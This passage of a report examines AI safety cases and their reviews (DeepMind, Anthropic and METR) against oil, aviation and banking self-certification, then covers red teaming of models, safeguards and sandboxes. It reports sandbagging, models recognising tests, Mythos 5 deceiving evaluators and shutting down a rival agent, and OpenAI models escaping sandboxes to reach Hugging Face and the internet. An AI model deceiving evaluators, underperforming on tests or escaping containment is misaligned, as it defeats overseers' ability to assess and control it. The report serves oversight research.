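The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. The nine tests involving configuration files all measured much the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests of situational awareness, not 11. A model with situational awareness might also fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, only the cover-up and monitor-evasion tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The tests on oversight patterns and on swaying decisions counted slightly against it.

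Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could undermine both sets of tests. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. This is a problem for an inability argument, because a model that is aware enough to recognise a test of its awareness has a reason to fail it.

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. In one they criticized the tests, and in another the reliance on human oversight. In the third they argued that no test of a model is enough without evidence about the company that runs it. Test results for one version may not apply to an updated version unless the company controls changes carefully. Managers under commercial pressure may also weaken the oversight that the case assumes, and DeepMind described no governance structure with the authority to stop them.

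### Which objections defeat the argument

Many of the objections to the scope would only narrow DeepMind's claim. Without running any new tests, DeepMind could define severe harm, name the teams and tools it had in mind, and limit the claim to scheming. Limiting the claim to scheming would also answer the objection about the misconfigured sandbox. An engineer who gives an agent too much access creates a real danger, but a safety case about scheming does not have to cover it. DeepMind would need a separate argument for that risk.

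The objection about human oversight is more damaging, because the whole stealth requirement depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees, and they offered two counter-examples.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone made a change through a privileged route, and the ordinary checks did not stop it even though nobody had concealed it.

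Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both disasters were accidents, whereas its claim is about deliberate sabotage. But if an honest mistake can get through ordinary checks and cause billions in losses, so could a deliberate change that looks like one. Making such a change would take competence and access, but far less stealth than the most skilled humans have. Without better evidence about oversight, DeepMind cannot justify setting its stealth threshold that high, and a model below it may still be dangerous.

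The other half of the premise, that scheming requires some situational awareness, is better supported. It is true almost by definition, because a model that doesn't know it is being supervised can hardly set out to deceive its supervisors. The reviewers accepted that DeepMind's sources support this claim, though the sources do not establish how much awareness scheming requires. DeepMind could drop the stealth branch and argue only that Gemini lacks the awareness to scheme. But its evidence would then be about three distinct tests, run on a model without the prompts, memory and tools that could make it more aware, and that is too little to support the claim that Gemini "could not" cause severe harm.

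One of the reviewers' objections would defeat almost any safety case of this kind. They argued that systems capable of severe harm usually need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system's behaviour alone. If they are right, no improvement to DeepMind's tests would have been enough.

The objections weaken the safety case but leave some reason to think that severe harm from scheming was unlikely, because in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at several things that a scheming model would need to do well. The reviewers did not claim that the model was dangerous, and none of the objections shows that it was. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

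The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be unfair if DeepMind meant it only as research. But the uncertainty about its purpose is itself a serious finding, because even a flawless safety case does not constrain a release if nobody has to consult it.

### Reviews with access to the company

Anthropic's staff and METR have reviewed the company's risk reports with much better access. The first report, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It put the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible".

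Anthropic was moderately confident that its model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It did not think these general claims were enough, so it also examined the most important routes to sabotage one by one. DeepMind's argument had relied only on what its model could not do, while Anthropic's also used evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, so a flaw in one part would weaken the argument less.

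Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job was to criticise the report. The team had the same information as the report's authors. It checked the facts and independently analysed many of the results, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. METR (2025) wrote an outside review after it read an unredacted version of the report, sent written questions and interviewed key employees.

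In both reviews, the reviewers accepted the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The drafting and the reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how sabotage might happen. It also changed how it trains models, so that their written reasoning would reflect their actual reasoning more faithfully and be easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers and chose to publish before settling the remaining disagreements.

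The reviews therefore had a practical effect, but they could not have prevented the model's release, because it was already in use. Anthropic (2025) had also determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a case. The reviews did not show what the company would do if its own reviewers rejected the conclusion.

METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, but its review was not entirely independent of the internal one, because Anthropic had given METR a draft of the internal review. DeepMind's outside reviewers recommend that reviewers form their own view before they see anyone else's. The agreement between METR and the Stress-Testing team would be stronger evidence if METR had done so. A reviewer who relies on interviews and internal documents can spot inconsistencies, but may not notice if the company leaves something out.

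#### METR's reviews in 2026

Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and planned to publish it shortly after the model's launch. METR reviewed a February version and a revised version from March. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic also asked its reviewers to judge whether the redactions were appropriate, which gives readers some protection against a company hiding weak evidence by calling it confidential.

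METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but reasoned weakly in several places. It mainly disputed whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect a misaligned model, since Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested. DeepMind's case had much the same problem. Giving reviewers better access to a company does not solve it, because internal documents cannot show how a model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test.

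METR was harsher about another report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR reached the same conclusion in an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

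By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled experiments, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival AI agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight claims. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. DeepMind's case had no such claim, which left it open to challenge when the reviewers thought of new risk pathways. Anthropic also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that its models may be better at covert action than it believes, or recognise tests more often.

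METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. thezvi summarised METR as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. The veto still matters because, if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have heard of it.

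METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's Risk Report, as part of a deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

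That disagreement matters even though both sides thought the risk was low. A company that recognises too late that a model has crossed a threshold can lose the time it needed to prepare, even if it judged the present risk correctly.

METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the argument for it. One explanation is that reviewers have other grounds for thinking the risk is low. For Opus 4.6, METR drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and on early results from unpublished tests. A reviewer who isn't convinced by the company's report can still be fairly sure that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This gets harder as models improve. Once a model is clearly capable of serious sabotage, the reviewer has to rely on the argument, and the flaws METR found will matter much more.

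### The critique from safety engineering

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Feakins and colleagues pointed out in March 2026 that researchers justify using safety cases for AI by citing the method's record in dangerous industries. That justification fails if they leave out the practices behind the record.

Their main complaint, that researchers write the case for a finished model, also applies after release. A case that a company writes once and files away can become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. DeepMind's outside reviewers similarly noted that the company had set an informal time limit on its case but no measurable conditions under which it would stop applying, even though the company was working to give its models some of the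 abilities the case assumed they lacked. Those abilities include planning and understanding other people's beliefs, which make a model more useful but also better at deception.

Feakins and colleagues also objected to two proposals by Clymer and colleagues. The first was to turn good safety arguments into fixed standards, the approach that safety cases were meant to improve on. The second was to have reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues replied that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them.

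The objection is not very convincing for risk cases. One ministry's rejection does not show that the idea is useless for AI, and the outside reviewers wrote counter-cases for much the same purpose, following 2020 advice from Bloomfield and other safety engineers. The reviewers found that counter-cases could bring out new doubts and organise existing ones into a stronger challenge.

The critique is stronger on the role of the company. Feakins and colleagues read earlier work by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggested the opposite may be true, since an opaque and powerful model needs a careful organisation around it. The outside reviewers' third counter-case supports this view. If a company can weaken its oversight after the tests, the test results alone cannot show that the deployment will stay safe.

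Other critics doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answered that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still applies to a company that chooses its conclusion first, because the format rewards persuasive arguments.

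Anthropic's approach partly avoids this problem. Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a preset limit. This gives them less reason to exaggerate. But the report also cannot fail, because it sets no limit for the risk to exceed. A safety case that states a limit gives reviewers a specific claim to reject.

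AI developers also cannot follow aviation in every respect. Engineers can build much of a jet engine's safety into its design because they understand well how its parts behave, whereas developers train a frontier model and then have to find out what it can do. A safety case for AI will therefore rely more on testing than one for an engine does, even at a company that follows every other recommendation. Developers can still use a safety case to make decisions during training, as OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require for reinforcement learning.

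## Safety cases and self-certification in oil, aviation and banking

Oil companies, defence contractors, aircraft makers and banks all check their own work, and regulators rely on the results. When these checks have failed, investigators have sometimes established who approved a document and who had not read it. This record is useful for judging AI developers' reviews because they also depend heavily on people the company pays.

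### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused an explosion and fire that killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, sharply criticised the operator, Occidental, and the government's safety inspectorate. An inspector had visited the platform in June 1988 without noticing that its system for controlling maintenance work was failing.

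The inspectors belonged to the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production. Some people saw this as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Cullen recommended moving safety inspection to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which had no responsibility for oil production. The government accepted all 106 of the report's recommendations. In April 1991, the department's safety staff became the core of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991).

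They also had far more colleagues. Barrell, the division's chief executive, reported in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that its staff had grown from about 100 to 226 in a year and that it aimed for about 400. The government planned to raise the division's annual budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

Under the new rules, the operator of each platform or rig had to write a safety case and submit it to HSE. The safety case had to show that the operator managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. The operator could decline a precaution whose cost was out of all proportion to the risk, but it had to justify the decision. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

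Critics objected that formal acceptance went further than the rules for hazardous plants on land, which only required companies to provide information. Barrell answered that it would be inconsistent to make operators demonstrate that they were safe and then neither accept nor reject the demonstration.

HSE published figures on the regulations' first two years in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). By March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 objections that operators had to resolve before HSE could accept their cases, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of cases, about 10% of the objections led to tangible improvements, such as new equipment. Operators met the rest by clarifying the argument or supplying more information. The larger changes HSE listed each cost between about £10,000 and £8 million.

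One rig owner could not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. It withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE had not needed to issue a formal refusal, and no dispute had yet gone to its senior board for review. The power to refuse evidently affected companies even when HSE did not use it. HSE had no way to measure this indirect effect but thought it might be as great as that of its objections, because operators prepared more carefully when they knew that someone would probe their work.

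HSE was less successful at reviewing designs early. Operators were supposed to submit a safety case for a new installation before making irrevocable decisions, but some submitted theirs too late for HSE's comments to make much difference. This was partly because the details emerge as a project develops, so a detailed safety case is almost bound to be late. AI developers have the same problem. They can describe a finished model's abilities much better than a planned one's, but by the time a model is finished they have chosen the training data and methods and spent the money.

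### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe. The design flaws that made this possible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each organisation did.

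BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It left the hot pipe, hazard H73, both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The customer, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and signed off BAE's work without reading its reports carefully. The team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself in the third phase, and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as "Tolerable".

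QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser but never clarified what that role involved. It sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the crucial handover meeting, and it approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the safety case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. This is a little unfair to BAE, because the ministry's own team made the final rating of hazard H73, and that misjudgment proved fatal. The team's role also complicates the review's recommendation that the military bring its safety cases in-house, because the team was already in-house. It needed people with the time and skill to question what BAE had given it.

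The review called the safety case a paperwork exercise because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. They therefore had little reason to look hard at an open hazard. The engineers and other staff at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew the aircraft best, but they had no part in the safety case and very few knew that it existed. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have been a warning, but the team did not rethink the risk.

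The ministry was also under pressure to save money. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer quoted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) said that officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they got ahead by being on top of their budgets.

BAE at first said that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause of the Nimrod crash, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company later accepted full responsibility for failings in its work and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

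The same weaknesses had appeared in the rail industry. Haddon-Cave pointed out that Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms, heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during a later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

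Haddon-Cave nevertheless considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. The review recommended shorter documents, a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to stop writers from assuming that a system was safe. The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator the ministry created after the review, still uses "safety case" in its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*. The manual devotes a chapter to the pitfalls of safety cases and uses the Nimrod as an example.

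QinetiQ's failure is particularly relevant to outside reviews of AI models because a company can truthfully report that an independent adviser approved its safety case even if the adviser read nothing. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are more informative than a bare statement of approval because METR describes what it read and what access it had.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

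American aircraft makers have long employed engineers who approve parts of a design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency does not have enough specialists to check every part itself, and the manufacturer's engineers often know the design better. For many years the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under a system that the agency introduced in 2005 and Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing chose the engineers and managed them in its own unit. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it.

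The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. The FAA also delegated approval of the system's safety assessment to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

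The House of Representatives' transportation committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several of these employees knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic.

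The survey does not prove that pressure caused anyone to wrongly approve MCAS, but Boeing had a clear financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

Delegation was only part of the failure, because a regulator that keeps the final decision still depends on the company for much of its information. The FAA's own staff decided how much training pilots would need. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff about MCAS. The FAA could have insisted on more training, but its officials did not know they had a reason to.

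Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee who acts on its behalf at a manufacturer of large airliners, and must assign its own specialists to advise them. The law forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work and sets penalties for interference. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate some decisions about new critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them.

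In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through salaries and the order of layoffs. An AI company can likewise give its safety reviewers a separate reporting line and still let people who want to launch a model control their pay and job security.

### Effective challenge in banks

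Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. A model with a mistaken assumption can lead a bank to take on far more risk than its managers realise, so banks employ validators to check the models their colleagues build.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main American bank regulators, called for "effective challenge" of these models, which they said depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the people who built the model and if their pay rewards good criticism. They must also understand the model well enough to find its faults and have enough influence to get others to act on what they find.

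The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026 but kept its central idea. It describes effective challenge as the work of experts with enough independence to stay objective and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined in the new guidance and that the other agencies' versions of the old text have also been withdrawn.

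Many AI reviews fall short of the requirement that reviewers have influence. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were competent and independent, but DeepMind did not have to change anything in response to their findings. Anthropic's Stress-Testing team and METR had some influence over the argument, because they got Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen, but neither could stop the model's use.

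The new guidance is also less forceful than the definition suggests. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation if it considers limits or closer monitoring. The Federal Reserve and its partners also hold that good validation depends more on the rigour of the work than on how the bank organises its risk staff. The 737 MAX case suggests that organisation matters as well, since competent engineers may keep quiet if the managers who want an approval also control their careers.

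The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The regulators plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). AI developers can still borrow the principle of effective challenge, but they cannot cite it as a standard that American bank regulators now apply to models like theirs.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

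Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) questions whether regulators should rely on safety cases and warns about confirmation bias in the people who write them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's findings about the Nimrod.

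*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an engineering mailing list post apparently by Leveson, argues that reviewers of safety cases suffer from the same bias as writers, and that few regulators can recruit people with the expertise to judge a different argument for every system. The post favours prescriptive rules based on past experience, which engineers can apply without having to be persuaded each time.

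Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime at HSE and later designed Australia's, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2014). Wilkinson agreed that confirmation bias was a problem, but argued that the remedy was rigorous challenge by a regulator, which Leveson had paid too little attention to. The Nimrod case fits this reply, since nobody outside the project examined the safety case properly. But the remedy is expensive, and HSE's plan to quadruple its offshore staff to carry it out gives some support to Leveson's worry about expertise.

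Leveson had also written that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and said that North Sea data did not support it. Even if the rates were higher, they would be weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation.

The evidence in favour of safety cases is not strong either. HSE compared the estimated risks on 13 offshore installations before and after planned safety work. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. But these figures were calculated from the operators' own safety cases rather than from recorded deaths, and they assume the operators would complete the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE also cautioned that other laws, business decisions and the shock of Piper Alpha had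 probably contributed.

The same evaluation found that the rules had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers generally thought safety had benefited, though many complained about the bureaucracy. Of the workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. Their confidence is weak evidence of safety, since the people responsible for the Nimrod were confident too. Almost a quarter of the workers also thought, wrongly, that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE.

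Wilkinson cited a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. The review found more mixed opinions about whether safety cases improve safety culture. Wilkinson conceded that there had been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and researchers can hardly prove that a safety case prevented one.

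Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, who research safety cases at the University of York and support their use, called the evidence for the method's value poor in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020). They described published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They added that most safety activities are equally untested, so researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than other ways of spending the same money and effort. Graydon and Holloway similarly observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that although aviation software has a good safety record, little is known about whether the standards behind it work.

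Habli and colleagues accepted that confirmation bias was a credible concern, but rejected some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Habli later co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticises AI researchers for doing this. An objection that the York group could dismiss for older industries may therefore be fair for AI.

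Engineers also disagree about how common confirmation bias is in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it. A contributor to the mailing list debate, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias, because companies present the same arguments for the same equipment whether or not the regulator asks for a safety case. But the arguments could be biased in both settings.

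Leveson's criticism of safety cases is more convincing for AI than the alternative of prescriptive rules. She cited American nuclear submarines as an example of a dangerous technology with strict requirements. Wilkinson answered that one navy runs a small number of similar submarines, whereas oil platforms vary too much for one set of rules to cover them all. With frontier models, the difficulty is instead that developers have too little experience of serious accidents to know which rules would have prevented them.

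On balance, the evidence suggests that writing a safety case for a demanding reviewer helps companies find hazards and fix some of them, but it does not show how many accidents this prevents. Without a demanding reviewer, a safety case can increase risk by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept looking for hazards.

### What does not carry over to AI

Oil companies can estimate many risks from records of how often valves leak and pumps fail, and they combine these rates to calculate the chance of a fire. Even so, some managers in HSE's survey doubted the figures for expected deaths, and HSE's assessors questioned some of the models and data behind them. AI developers have no comparable records for a model that deceives its users or helps with an attack. Attackers, unlike faulty equipment, also change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

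A bank's validator can also compare the losses a lending model predicted with those the bank later suffered, and the bank can then correct or replace the model. AI developers can do something similar for frequent, minor failures, but they cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to find out whether their estimate of catastrophic risk was right.

Platforms and aircraft also stay in service for decades, so a careful assessment remains useful for a long time. HSE had received all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the end of November 1993, and sixteen months later it had finished assessing 92. A frontier model could be obsolete before a regulator working at that pace reached a decision, and its developer may change the model's tools or safeguards during the review. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took almost as long as DeepMind had expected the case to remain valid.

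A long record without a disaster can create false confidence that a system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod. AI developers could make the same mistake over a shorter period by treating the absence of a disaster with earlier models as evidence that the next model is safe. That inference is weaker for AI than for the Nimrod, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

The British offshore regime also depended on HSE's power to reject a safety case, because an operator could not lawfully keep its platform running without HSE's acceptance. In the United States, a developer can deploy a frontier model without a regulator accepting its safety case. Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. An AI developer could give its internal reviewers a veto, but they would still be working for the developer.

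A regulator also needs staff and information to refuse approval. The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing and did not know enough about MCAS to object. HSE's Offshore Safety Division already had 108 inspectors in 1992, before the first safety cases were due.

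## How internal red teams test models and safeguards

AI developers rely on red teams to find many of the dangers in a new model, and reviewers can only object to dangers that someone has found. A red team may test the model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards against misuse, its own tendencies, or the sandbox that contains it. A reassuring result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model with excellent misuse filters may still try to leave its sandbox. Weak safeguards also don't prove that a model has dangerous abilities, since it may answer every dangerous question but know too little to help anyone.

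### Dangerous abilities

Testers who look for dangerous abilities want to know how much harm the model could help someone do without safeguards. Refusals would hide these abilities, so developers sometimes give expert testers a version without guardrails, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found in a survey of early practice. The testers set tasks that a real attacker would have to complete and compare the model's work with that of people whose skill level they know.

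Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) summarised a year of red teaming across four model releases. The models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in some areas of biology. Anthropic judged that they were still too weak to raise national security risks substantially. Decision-makers mainly need this kind of judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which OpenAI includes in its Capabilities Report.

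Scoring is difficult because a dangerous answer may look convincing but be wrong. Microsoft's AI red team uses AI models to score simple outputs, such as hate speech, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team found these models less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, so it asks specialists to judge answers on those subjects.

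A model's abilities also depend on what people connect it to. Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. They showed that the combined system could run a voice scam without a human operator, which a written test of the model alone would not have revealed.

### Safeguards against misuse

A team that tests safeguards assumes the model could help an attacker and tries to get that help past the refusals, filters and monitors. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

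A red team can test safeguards better if it knows how they work. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections during the tests so that the institute could attack the others separately. Separate tests are useful for a safety case that relies on several layers, because a test of the whole system may not show whether one layer is stopping all the attacks.

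Counting the harmful answers a team obtains can be misleading, because one jailbreak that works on every question is worse than several that each work once. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, in which participants had to get the model to answer a prohibited question about weapons at each level. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams won rewards, and one passed every level with a single jailbreak.

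A report to the decision-maker should cover how much help the team got from the model, how long it took, how skilled the testers were, whether the same method would work again, and which version they attacked. In May 2025, Anthropic supported its case for new safeguards with large-scale red teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous exchanges) and more recent tests of the versions it was about to release. The earlier results support the case only if later changes to the classifiers have not introduced new weaknesses.

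### The model's own tendencies

In some tests, the red team checks what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The testers place the model in a simulated workplace where breaking a rule would help it finish its task or would seem likely to go unnoticed. They score how often and how seriously it misbehaves and whether it conceals what it did, and they may also read its reasoning.

The decision-maker receives these rates, along with examples and a judgment of the overall risk. That judgment can change for reasons that test scores don't reflect. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026 and attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

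Testers can also miss kinds of misbehaviour they did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had caught none of these failures, so staff in effect did some of the red team's work, using a model that already had real access. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

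### Sandboxes

In a containment test, the attacker is usually an AI model with tools that tries to reach the internet or another system that should be closed to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the standard that breaking into one component should not be enough to get out. Testers can therefore check whether a single breach lets the model escape, but how quickly monitors notice an escape also matters. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

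OpenAI replayed its July incident, in which models broke into Hugging Face, to see whether its new monitoring system would have caught it. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the people who built the system already knew about the incident.

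A better test came by accident in September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed its research environments the month before but had missed a way out, while the monitoring worked as intended. Decision-makers need both results to judge whether all the protections together are sufficient.

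### What a clean result proves

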